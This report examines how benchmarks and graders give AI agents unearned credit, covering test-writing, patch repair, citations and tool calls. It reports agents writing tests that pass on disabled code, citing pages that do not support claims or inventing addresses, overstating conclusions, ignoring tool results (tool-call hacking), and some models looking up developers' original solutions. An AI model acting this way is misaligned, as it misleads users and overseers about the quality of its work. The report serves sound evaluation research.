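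In one failure, GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that processes incoming mail in a document-management program. It chose a mailbox in which every message had already been read, then asserted that the function returned zero, made no calls to the mail server, and left two messages in place. The disabled version of the function, which only returns zero, also meets all three conditions. The reference solution tests cases where the function has to act, such as deleting messages so that a mailbox shrinks from three to one.

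GPT-5.4's scenario resembles the requests in τ-bench that an agent should refuse, where the right result looks the same as no result. The test still checks a real requirement, because a function that deleted old messages would fail it. Raghavendra and colleagues complain that agents rarely test what should stay unchanged. Under their rule, however, a test that checks only that nothing changed passes on the disabled code, so the agent fails the task. An agent can satisfy both demands by checking for a change and a non-change in the same test, for example that the function deletes one message and keeps another.

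*SWE Atlas* always lets the agent read the code it is testing. In *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to write a complete test suite for each of 165 command-line applications from a written specification alone. The specifications have a median length of over 5,000 words.

Each test suite gets two scores. Validity is the share of its tests that pass on a correct reference program. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the valid tests kill. It excludes invalid tests because a test that always fails would kill every mutant and give the suite a perfect mutation score.

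The mutants are also harder to catch than ones that simply swap a plus sign for another operator. Each application has 74 on average, and each mutant breaks a single requirement while leaving the rest of the program working. For 73% of the mutants, exactly one test in the reference suite detects the fault. In one example, a search tool should accept several files, but the mutant ignores the second. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one file and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5 tested it with two and caught it.

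Four models appear in the results of both benchmarks:

| Model | SWE Atlas: tasks passed | TestSuiteBench: mutation score | TestSuiteBench: valid tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.2% | 55.5% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53.7% | 37.9% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 50.1% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.9% | 37.7% | 94.4% |

Claude Fable 5.1 leads the *SWE Atlas* leaderboard with 67.0%. The best score was 44.4% when the benchmark's paper came out in May 2026, so models have improved quickly. The comparison is loose, because Scale Labs changed the tasks in July after noticing that some models were looking up the original developers' solutions.

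The main finding of *TestSuiteBench* is the gap between the last two columns of the table. Nearly all of Opus 5's tests were correct, but together they missed almost half of the faults. A grader that checked only whether the tests pass would score Opus 5 at 96%. The agents understood what the programs should do but didn't test enough of it. When Egashira and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the working program as well as the specification, validity rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

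Some of the misses were closer to token acts. One program generates command-completion scripts for several shells, and a mutant of it produced a Zsh script when the user asked for an Elvish one. Opus 5 had written a test that requested the Elvish script, but the Zsh script passed because the test checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands.

A mutation score means little unless you know what the mutants were. Opus 5 scored 81.8% in the 240-project study, where the agent could read the code and the mutants were generic edits. It scored 55.5% in *TestSuiteBench*, where it couldn't read the code and an agent had designed each mutant to break one specific requirement. The reference suite kills every mutant in *TestSuiteBench*, but only because the researchers kept mutants that it killed, so the 55.5% doesn't show that a human tester would have done better.

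### Claude's tests against those of Django and Pandas

Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*, compared tests written by agents and by people, test by test, and concluded that the agents' tests are no weaker. The human tests came from Django and from Pandas, a widely used data analysis library. The AI tests came mainly from Extractor, a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 built over several weeks. Leith had never told the model how to write tests, and nobody had asked for tests in 78% of the cases where it wrote or edited them.

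When Leith undid the code change that came with each test, 96.6% of Claude's tests failed, as they should, compared with 97.7% of Django's and 95.4% of Pandas's. Some of those failures prove little, since a test of a new function fails once the function is gone, whatever the test asserts. Leith therefore also made small edits to the changed lines. Claude's tests caught 53.2% of these edits, Django's 48.0% and Pandas's 45.0%.

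These percentages are lower than those in the 240-project study partly because they describe single tests, and a single test is not expected to catch every fault in the code it runs.

The result is good evidence against the idea that AI tests are usually empty, but some difference is still possible. AI agents separately reviewed test design and found a moderate flaw in 19.4% of Claude's tests, compared with 12.9% of Django's and 14.8% of Pandas's. Extractor is also Leith's own project. Leith checked two outside projects with tests that Claude had helped write, and the tests for one of them, Quay, caught 44.8% of mutants. That result doesn't rule out a rate up to 7.8 percentage points worse than Django's.

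The 240-project study also found agents and people about equally likely to write a vacuous test. Given these results, a grader should not assume a test is worthless because an agent wrote it. The results also give no reason to credit a test merely for existing, since human tests can be empty too. One Django test was meant to check for both an error and a deprecation warning, but the error prevented the second check from running.

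Leith found that low mutation scores help find bad tests but don't reliably show whether any one test is bad. Of the 42 Extractor tests with the lowest scores, 5 had a real defect, while none of the 25 with the highest scores did. But one defective test killed 57% of its mutants. The function it tested handled upper-case and lower-case text separately, the test tried only upper case, and most of the mutants changed code outside both parts.

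### A perfect score from tests that were already failing

Mutation testing is itself an automated grader, and it can give unearned credit. Hill maintains a program that checks the evidence behind published results and rejects any bundle of files that is inconsistent. Hill deleted the program's rejection statements one at a time and reran its tests to see whether they would fail. They failed for only 37 of 112 deletions, a score of 0.330.

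Hill then fixed four security flaws, which added seven refusals, and ran the measurement again. The result was 119 out of 119, but the true figure was 39.

Two of the tests were already failing before the tool deleted anything, because a new rule had correctly started to reject some older bundles. The tool treated any failure as proof that the tests had caught the deletion, so it recorded every deletion as caught.

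Hill's tool now runs only if every test passes on the unmodified program. *TestSuiteBench* guards against the same error by discarding tests that fail on the reference program.

Hill later wrote tests for the refusals one by one and reached a genuine 1.000, with 143 of 143 deletions caught. Hill acknowledges that much of that gain came from writing tests to match the measurement. Even then, an outside engineer found that the program accepted a bundle in which one file was only a link to something outside the bundle. Nobody had written a refusal for that case, and mutation testing cannot reveal a missing check because it only breaks code that exists.

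### When the benchmark's own tests are too thin

The same weakness appears when the grader supplies the tests and the agent supplies the code. A faulty patch that passes the benchmark's tests is like a mutant that survives in mutation testing.

SWE-bench Verified takes its tests from the changes developers made to fix each bug. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that developers write such tests to validate one specific change, so the tests can be too strict for other correct solutions. They can also be too lenient, because developers checking one specific change don't need to anticipate every wrong solution. This is why the Django patch that left the explicit flush command broken still passed.

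Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that between 5% and 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks are flawed, meaning incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to solve. False passes could be more common than that, because a clear and solvable task can still have tests that accept a bad patch.

Experienced developers can review patches for problems that tests miss. In August 2025, METR published a small study of 18 tasks from two open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' own tests, which it had not seen, 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to use as it stood.

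Only 4 of those 15 had passed the tests, and one of the 4 had the core functionality wrong. The other three did what the task asked, but all 4 lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a developer would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing submission usable, on tasks that had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours. Most of the remaining work in this study was therefore on things the tests weren't designed to measure. Four passing submissions are too few to estimate reliably how often tests approve code that doesn't work.

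In March 2026, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it into main means accepting it. Four people who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing who or what had written them. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

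The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR divided the agents' approval rates by 68%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. The agents' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' judgement than under the automated grader.

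METR sorted these rejections by their main reason. Some patches failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, while others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The working patches deserved credit for the fix, so the 24 points overstate how often a repair that didn't work passed thin tests.

The mix of reasons also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was a shift from patches that failed the tests to patches that passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality. It was the newest model in the study, so the rates may not hold for agents in late 2026.

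## Citations that do not support the claim

A citation is meant to let a reader who doubts a claim check whether the source supports it. But a link, like a passing test, can be present without showing what it is supposed to show. Adding a link is easy, but finding a page that supports the claim takes reading.

Citations matter most for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with links throughout. A grader can ask five questions about each claim, in rising order of difficulty:

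1. Is there a link?
2. Does it open?
3. Is the page on the topic of the claim?
4. Does the page support the claim?
5. Did the agent rely on the page when it wrote the claim?

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a citation that fails only because the source does not support the claim. A report states that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms that approximates a function near a point, and links to a free calculus textbook. The link opens and the book covers Taylor series, but it contradicts the claim by defining a Taylor series as an infinite sum.

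If the agent had written "infinite" instead, the book would support the claim, but the citation still wouldn't show where the agent got it. Taylor series appear many times in a language model's training data, so the agent could have written the sentence from memory and then looked for a page to cite. A reader could use the link to check the claim, but would be misled if they took it as evidence of research.

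The Taylor series claim comes from a report that the researchers filled with deliberate errors to test judges. The report contains 624 claim-link pairs. The link opens in 98.4% of them and the page is relevant in 79.3%, but the page supports the claim in only 18.4%. A grader that only checks whether links open would therefore give the report nearly full marks, while one that checks support would score it very low.

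### Where common graders stop

Some graders are designed to check citations without checking whether they support the claim. In *GANDR* (2026), which concerns legal answers, the strict accuracy score checks whether citations resolve and have the right format. A language model checks support in a separate audit.

Other judge prompts require more than a shared topic but less than full support for the claim. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the judge to rate a source extract as relevant if it backs some key points of the statement. The textbook could pass under that rule, since a Taylor series does approximate a function near a point.

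*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 100 research tasks written by experts. One of its scores checks whether cited pages support the claims, and another largely ignores citations. For the first, a judge lists each statement with the address it cites and merges duplicates. A program then fetches the text of each page, and the judge decides whether that text gives enough evidence for the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statement-address pairs that pass. In 2025 it was 78.0% for OpenAI's deep research agent, 81.4% for Google's and 90.2% for Perplexity's.

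The benchmark's report-quality score compares each report with a reference report on comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well it follows the instructions. Before the judge reads the reports, a program removes the citation formatting, because long or complex citations can interfere with the scoring. This is sensible, but a high quality score is therefore no evidence that the cited sources support the report's claims.

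A grader could also check whether the source is reliable. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, no current benchmark checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to source reliability.

### "Cited but Not Verified"

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the answers to these questions can differ. It tested 14 models on research queries from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a benchmark for agents that browse the web. For each query, an agent searched the web and wrote a report with links.

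A program without a language model then split the report into sentences and paired each sentence with its links. If a link came at the end of a passage, the program also assigned it to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no link of its own. Another program fetched the pages, and each pair received three scores of 0 or 1:

- **Link Works** is 1 if the address returns accessible content.
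- **Relevant Content** is 1 if a judge finds that the page addresses the topic of the claim.
- **Fact Check** is 1 if a judge finds that the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the claim. It is 0 if the page contradicts them or leaves them out, or if the judge is uncertain.

| Model | Link works | Relevant | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
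| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are 2 percentage points apart on relevance but 29 points apart on support. At least 46% of GPT-5.4's citations led to a relevant page that did not support the claim, compared with at least 19% for Opus 4.5. Grading only up to relevance would also reverse some rankings. GPT-5.4 scores higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 on links and relevance but 21 points lower on support.

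The full set had 130 queries, but each model may have run on fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a cited report for 83.3% of its queries, which matches 25 out of 30 but no whole number out of 130. All the other success rates also fit a total of 30. With only 30 queries per model, the differences between models would be less certain.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why a cited page can be relevant to a claim without supporting it. Many retrieval systems rank pages by how similar their text is to the query. A search for evidence that a treatment reduces a symptom brings up pages that mention both, whether they report a benefit, report none or study something else. An agent that cites the closest match will usually cite a page on the right topic, but text similarity doesn't measure whether the page's conclusion supports the claim.

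Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls an agent could make, from 2 to 150, for two models. The share of supported citations fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

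The scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so a grader that used only those two would have missed the decline. The paper's headline figure, a 42% drop, is the mean of a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls.

The paper attributes the decline to information overload, meaning that the models lose track of which source contained what. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes, because an agent with two tool calls can cite only a few pages and may make fewer and simpler claims. The paper also doesn't give the number of citations behind each figure, so GPT-5.4's last drop, from 37.2% to 16.7%, could be partly noise.

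### How much of the gap is real

Four features of the method could make support look worse than it was.

Onweller and colleagues call the third score factual accuracy, but a true claim linked to the wrong page gets a zero. GPT-5.4's score of 47.7% therefore doesn't mean that more than half of its claims were false. Counting missing support as a failure is fair when the question is whether the citation supports the claim. Counting uncertain cases as failures is harsher, since the evidence may be in a chart or table that the program failed to extract.

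Truncation could matter more. The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't mention a similar limit for the support judge. If there was one, it would produce the pattern in the results, because the opening of a page usually shows its topic, while the figure that supports a claim may come much later.

The pairing rule can also penalize correct citations. Suppose an agent writes three sentences and puts a link after the last, meaning it only for that sentence. If the page supports only that sentence, the agent scores one out of three. When a sentence cites two pages that each support half of it, the judge checks each page separately and may fail both.

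The judge can also make mistakes. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automated checkers on the same cited answers. The checkers marked from about 3% to about 18% of the citations as unsupported, and most of the difference came from strict checkers that rejected good citations.

On scientific claims that people had labelled, GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the citations that supported the claim. A smaller model, AttrScore-3B, accepted 90% of the supporting citations but also 46% of those that did not support the claim. An agent whose citations were all sound would therefore get the same 46% score from GPT-4o as an agent whose citations were all unsound would get from AttrScore-3B.

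The judge that Onweller and colleagues used was probably better than either, since they calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand. But the paper gives no error rates, and in other studies judges were sometimes more lenient than people and sometimes stricter. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a judge agreed in 69% of cases on whether a claim had full support, and the judge was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted. A lenient judge would make the gap look too small.

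The older scores from DeepResearch Bench give another reason to distrust the exact level. Research agents from 2025 scored 78% to 90% for citation accuracy there, while the newer leading models scored 39% to 77% here, on queries drawn partly from the same benchmark. Models are unlikely to have become that much worse at citing within a year. A more plausible explanation is that DeepResearch Bench lets a judge decide which statement each link belongs to, whereas the newer method spreads links over earlier sentences.

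The differences between models are more trustworthy than the absolute levels. If a judge makes errors at the same rates for every model, those errors shrink the measured differences, so they can't have created the 29-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5. Writing style might account for some of the gap, since a model that puts one link after a long paragraph loses more under the pairing rule than one that links every sentence.

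### Invented addresses and unrelated references

Nearly all the links from leading models worked in that study, but earlier models did worse. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links that 10 models and agents had produced for DeepResearch Bench tasks. Between 5% and 18% did not open, depending on the model. They counted an address as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of the page. By that definition, 3% to 13% of all addresses were invented.

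Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the highest rate, at 13.3%, although its reports scored highest for quality in tests by Du and colleagues. OpenAI's deep research agent had more dead links than most, at 10.1%, but about two thirds of them pointed to pages that had once existed. Rao and colleagues regard their estimates of invented addresses as lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, and counting real pages it never copied as invented pushes the estimates up.

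Broken links are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests whether an address works, and the share of broken links fell below 1% for all three. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. But the program doesn't check what the page contains, so the Taylor series link would pass, and so would any live page an agent substituted for an invented address.

Academic references can also be real but irrelevant. In *BizSage*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, to check the references in literature surveys by several AI research systems. One system, InternAgent-1.5, produced 98 citations in 20 surveys. Only 5 were invented, but about 40% of the valid ones came from unrelated fields. A grader that checked only whether each reference existed would have accepted these unrelated citations.

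Wu and colleagues call this domain drift. Their sample is small, and they were comparing InternAgent-1.5 with a system of their own. In the study by Onweller and colleagues, leading models had relevance scores above 80%, which suggests that the problem is less common in ordinary web research.

### Tracing an error through a pipeline

Many deep research systems split the work among several agents. Searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator combines the notes into the final report. A statement can lose its link or change its meaning whenever it passes from one agent to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors in three open-source systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench.

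Their method starts with a faulty sentence in the final report. A judge compares the sentence only with the material that the orchestrator received, and looks for four errors:

- The material does not support the sentence, so the agent made up at least part of it.
- The material supports the sentence but had no citation itself.
- The material had citations, but the agent left them all out.
- The agent kept some citations but not all the ones it needed.

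If the orchestrator made none of these errors, the judge repeats the test on the agent that supplied the material, and so on back to the web pages. On 50 sentences that people also labelled, the method's label matched theirs 76% of the time.

Citation recall, the share of sentences needing citations that have citations supporting them, was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. The method may overstate this share because it checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first error. If both the researcher and the orchestrator mishandled a statement, it attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

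The type of error matters for deciding what counts as a token act. In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors were fabrications. Most of the others were statements that the agent's material supported but whose citations were missing or incomplete.

TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, showed the reverse. Inventions accounted for 95% of its errors, and its orchestrator often attached a precise, made-up statistic to a source that did not contain it. Its report-quality score was still competitive with MS-Agent's.

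Two simple changes to AI-Q each raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70% on 50 tasks, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points. One instructed the orchestrator not to use information without citations, and the other gave it extracts from the sources instead of the researcher's notes. The quality score stayed at 52.6 with the instruction and fell to 52.4 with the extracts, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen no reason to make either change.

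Rasheed and colleagues argue that developers should make such tracing possible from the start by storing a link between each claim and the passage behind it. They call this claim-level auditability and propose measuring how many claims have a recorded source, whether those sources support the claims, whether the report shows conflicting evidence, and how much effort an audit takes. Effort matters because a reader can hardly check a report with hundreds of links if each one leads to a long document with no passage marked.

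### Whether the agent relied on the source

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the statement also depended on the source. A grader can judge correctness by comparing the statement with the source, but faithfulness depends on how the agent produced the statement.

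Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether a model relies on the sources it cites by tampering with the sources. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about the actor. The researchers then copied four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of another passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. When they asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the original passage was still there.

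Such tampering moved 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Further training that rewarded only correct answers did not reduce the problem. The test is only suggestive, because the added words make the cartoon passage somewhat relevant to the claim. An unchanged citation also does not prove that the model relied on its source.

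Logs give more direct evidence for newer models. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited across 65 research reports, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked almost entirely from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters. An agent can rely on an extract without opening the page, so it may still have used the sources it didn't open. But a short extract can easily omit the conditions under which a finding holds.

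The same study tested whether a report's main conclusions were stronger than its cited sources justified. One agent collected supporting evidence from those sources, another looked for evidence against the conclusion or limits on it, and a judge gave a score from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treated a score of 3 or more as material overstatement and 4 or more as severe.

| System | Materially overstated conclusions | Severely overstated |
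|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

These figures cover the same 65 questions, though one or two reports are missing for some systems. They aren't comparable with the support scores from Onweller and colleagues because they concern broad conclusions rather than single sentences, and the method searches for counterevidence. They may also be too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings of material overstatement. Still, the figures show that newer models often claim more than their sources support, but rarely write a conclusion with no support at all.

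Singha Roy and colleagues then had two of the models write their reports again, this time with the full text of the cited documents and instructions to match each claim to the evidence. The share of conclusions with material overstatement fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. When the models had the documents but not the instructions, it fell only to 23% and 51%, so the full text alone produced about a third of the improvement.

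## Tool calls that change nothing or go unused

An agent can call a tool and accomplish nothing. A write call should change something, for example by issuing a refund or adding an order to a patient's record. A lookup call should find something out, for example by searching the web or reading a file. Both leave the same surface marker, an entry in the log.

A tool call is nominal if it achieves nothing beyond adding an entry to the log. A write call is nominal when it changes nothing, and a lookup call is nominal when the agent doesn't use the result in what it does next. Nominal writes are easier to detect because a grader can compare the stored records before and after the call. Nominal lookups are harder to detect because a lookup affects only the agent's later reasoning and actions, and a useful result may confirm what the agent already planned to do.

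### A medical record that never changes

MedAgentBench tests agents in a simulated hospital record system. Physicians wrote its 300 tasks, half of which ask for information and half for an action, such as ordering a drug. The agent uses FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. It sends GET requests to read records and POST requests to write them.

The benchmark passes only GET requests to the record system. When an agent sends a POST request, the benchmark checks that its contents can be parsed, then replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully" without writing anything to the records.

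Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, traced how the grader scores such a request. It searches the transcript for the success message and scores the request that came with it. For 60 of the 150 action tasks, the transcript is the only evidence it uses. For the other 90, it also checks the stored records, but it still scores the write from the transcript.

The benchmark's original paper reports success rates on the action tasks for 12 models, ranging from 0% to 71.33%. No agent ever changed a record, so these rates measure only how often each model sent a correct request. That skill is still worth measuring, because a real record system would also need correct requests.

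This is token credit, but the fault lies entirely with the benchmark, since no agent could have done better. The benchmark may even put careful agents at a disadvantage, because an agent that checks the record for its order will find nothing there and may sensibly send the order again, which an agent that never checks would have no reason to do.

*World Feedback for Clinical Agents* reports a weakness in MedAgentBench similar to the one that let an agent that returned empty responses pass τ-bench tasks. An agent could score up to 41.7% by finishing without acting, which would make inaction the best strategy for a model in training. A revised version with 508 tasks lowers this maximum to 8.9%. The older benchmark is still in use, and *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, includes its second version.

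### Whether disclosing a simplification is enough

The MedAgentBench paper discloses that POST requests don't reach the record system and that the grader checks what the requests contain. Its designers could argue that a disclosed simplification is not a defect, since every simulation leaves something out.

Bellibatlu and colleagues accept disclosure as a defence only if the agent can read it. The benchmark measures the agent's behaviour, which depends on the prompt, the tool descriptions and the tools' replies. The agent can't learn from any of these that its orders have no effect. A note in a paper or a code comment therefore doesn't count under their rule.

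The designers' defence works better for the score than for the success message. Readers of the paper can correctly interpret a 70% success rate as the rate of well-formed and appropriate requests. But the agent still receives a false message, regardless of any explanation in the paper.

The stricter rule has a drawback, because an agent that knows its orders have no effect may behave differently from one working on real records. A neutral reply such as "request received" would avoid the false claim without revealing the simulation.

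Bellibatlu and colleagues also count correcting a tool's description as a full repair, just as they do correcting its code. The new description would match what the tool does, but the grader would still be scoring requests. To measure changes to records, a benchmark has to perform the write and then read the result back.

It is practical for a benchmark to perform the write. *PhysicianBench* (2026) gives every task its own record server in an isolated container, and its agents create medication orders and referrals through POST requests. MedAgentBench could have done the same, but its designers chose a simpler system.

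### A phone line that the tool should refuse

A tool may also perform a write that it should have rejected. The customer-service benchmark tau2-bench has a tool that adds mobile data to a phone line. According to its description, the tool checks that the line is active and returns an error if it is not.

Bellibatlu and colleagues turned this description into a contract, a set of conditions that a program can check. One clause says that if the line isn't active, the tool must raise an error and leave the database unchanged. Their checker then tested the clause:

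1. It searched the benchmark's data for a line that broke the condition and found a customer whose line was suspended.
2. It saved a copy of the database and asked the tool to add 40 GB to that line.
3. It compared the new database with the copy.

The tool increased the line's added data from 0 to 40 GB, created an $80 draft bill, and reported success. The code for the missing check is still in the program but is commented out.

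This call changed the database, so it was not nominal, but it exposes a weakness in checking the final state. If the tool writes something it shouldn't, the grader marks the result as a success.

There is no evidence that the fault has changed a published score. The reference solutions for 1,120 tasks use the tool, but none uses it on an inactive line. The researchers therefore built 1,120 artificial runs, one per task, in which the agent suspends the line, adds the data and then reactivates the line. The grader gave every run full marks. After the researchers restored the missing check, the tool no longer added the data and the grader failed every run.

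The grader therefore can't detect the fault when a run triggers it. The figure of 1,120 comes from how the researchers built the experiment, so it doesn't measure how often a real agent would add data to a suspended line.

Another tau2-bench tool cancels a flight reservation but never makes the seats available again. The grader compares the final database with the one the reference solution produces. Both runs use the same faulty tool, so both databases can be wrong in the same way and still match. No reference solution triggers this fault either.

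### Seven defects in 34 tools

The audit covered 34 tools in four benchmarks. It confirmed seven defects in the tools, in addition to the MedAgentBench grader's reliance on the success message. The other two benchmarks were AgentDojo, which tests whether hostile text can hijack an agent, and MM-ToolSandbox, which tests agents on tasks that involve images.

| Benchmark | Tool | What it should do | What it does |
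|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Write requests | Execute the write | Writes nothing and reports success |
| tau2-bench | Add mobile data | Refuse a line that isn't active | Adds data to a suspended line and bills for it |
| tau2-bench | Cancel a reservation | Release the seats | Leaves the seats taken |
| AgentDojo | Update a scheduled payment | Turn repetition on or off | Can turn it on but not off, and reports an update either way |
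| AgentDojo | Reserve a rental car | Store the end time | Includes the end time in its confirmation but doesn't store it |
| AgentDojo | Invite a user to Slack | Send the invitation to the given email address | Ignores the address |
| MM-ToolSandbox | List Venmo activity | Sort as requested | Ignores the sort setting |

A confirmation message is poor evidence of a write. The car rental tool's message, for example, repeats the end time the agent supplied, so it looks as if the tool has processed that time. No task in the benchmark uses this tool, so the defect can't have affected any scores.

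The researchers chose two of the benchmarks after finding defects in them, so seven defects in 34 tools is not a general defect rate. They give a rate only for AgentDojo, where they eventually examined all 25 tools that change data and found that at least 5 did not work as described.

The real number could be higher, because the checker missed 33 of the 51 faults that the researchers planted in working tools. It caught 11, and the remaining 7 produced errors or couldn't be tested. For 29 of the 33 misses, the contract covered the fault but no test call revealed it. Reading the code by hand uncovered seven of the eight main findings, so a clean result from the checker is weak evidence that a tool works.

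The checker can also mistake a correct result for a fault. None of its 25 flags on planted faults was a false alarm, but it flagged two of five harmless cases that the researchers had chosen to resemble faults. In one, it called a tool to set a reservation's baggage to the number of bags already booked. The record correctly stayed the same, but the checker flagged the tool as having ignored the request.

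### A reward that ignores what the search returned

A database comparison reveals nothing about lookup calls, because a search leaves the records unchanged. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied research agents that learn to use search tools through reinforcement learning. The usual reward for such an agent is:

R = λ × format + (1 − λ) × answer

The format score checks that the agent's messages and tool calls are well formed, and the answer score checks the final answer. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each.

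For example, suppose λ is 0.2 and both scores range from 0 to 1. An agent that searches, reads the results and gives the right answer earns 1, and so does an agent that searches but ignores the results and gives the same answer from memory. The formula doesn't include the content the tool returned, so training doesn't favor the first agent.

Ma and colleagues call this tool-call hacking. The agent earns high reward through well-formed calls and right answers, but its reasoning and actions don't depend on what the tools return. The researchers argue that this is more likely with search tools than with calculators or code, whose output often becomes the answer directly.

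One symptom they report is that the agent's choice of tools narrows during training. They retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with more tools. The resulting agent, DeepResearcher+, made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens web pages.

Relying mostly on one tool, or searching without opening pages, is weak evidence of hacking by itself. One tool may work best for most questions, and search results can include enough text to answer a question. Varied tool use doesn't show that an agent uses the results either, since it could divide its calls evenly among all its tools and ignore everything they return.

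### Altering the evidence

A more direct test is to alter what the tool returned and see whether the agent's answer changes. It works like this:

1. Save the agent's run up to the point where the tool replies.
2. Make a second version in which the reply has the same form but different content.
3. Let the agent continue from both versions, several times each, because its output varies between runs.
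4. Compare the answers.

Suppose the real page gives a date as 1912 and the altered page gives it as 1921. If the agent answers "1912" in nine out of ten runs with either page, the page made no difference. If it answers "1912" in nine out of ten runs with the real page but only one in ten with the altered page, it was relying on the page.

In one demonstration, Ma and colleagues replaced a tool's entire reply with the word "content". DeepResearcher continued as though it had found the information. The agent they had trained with new rewards marked the reply as unhelpful and said it would try another tool. They describe this contrast as typical but don't report how often it occurred.

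An unchanged answer can be misleading, because the agent may have found the same information elsewhere. In *Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025), hiding the part of an image that a tool had selected made no difference, because the tool selected another part. In 77 cases, the researchers then hid the evidence the agent had acted on. The agent's Brier score, which measures the error of probability forecasts, rose by 0.029, so the hidden evidence had been helping it.

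A search can also be useful when its results contain no part of the answer. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) notes that a document may supply the term that makes the next search work. A grader that checks only whether a document contains the answer would wrongly count such a search as unused. The agent therefore has to finish the task after the change.

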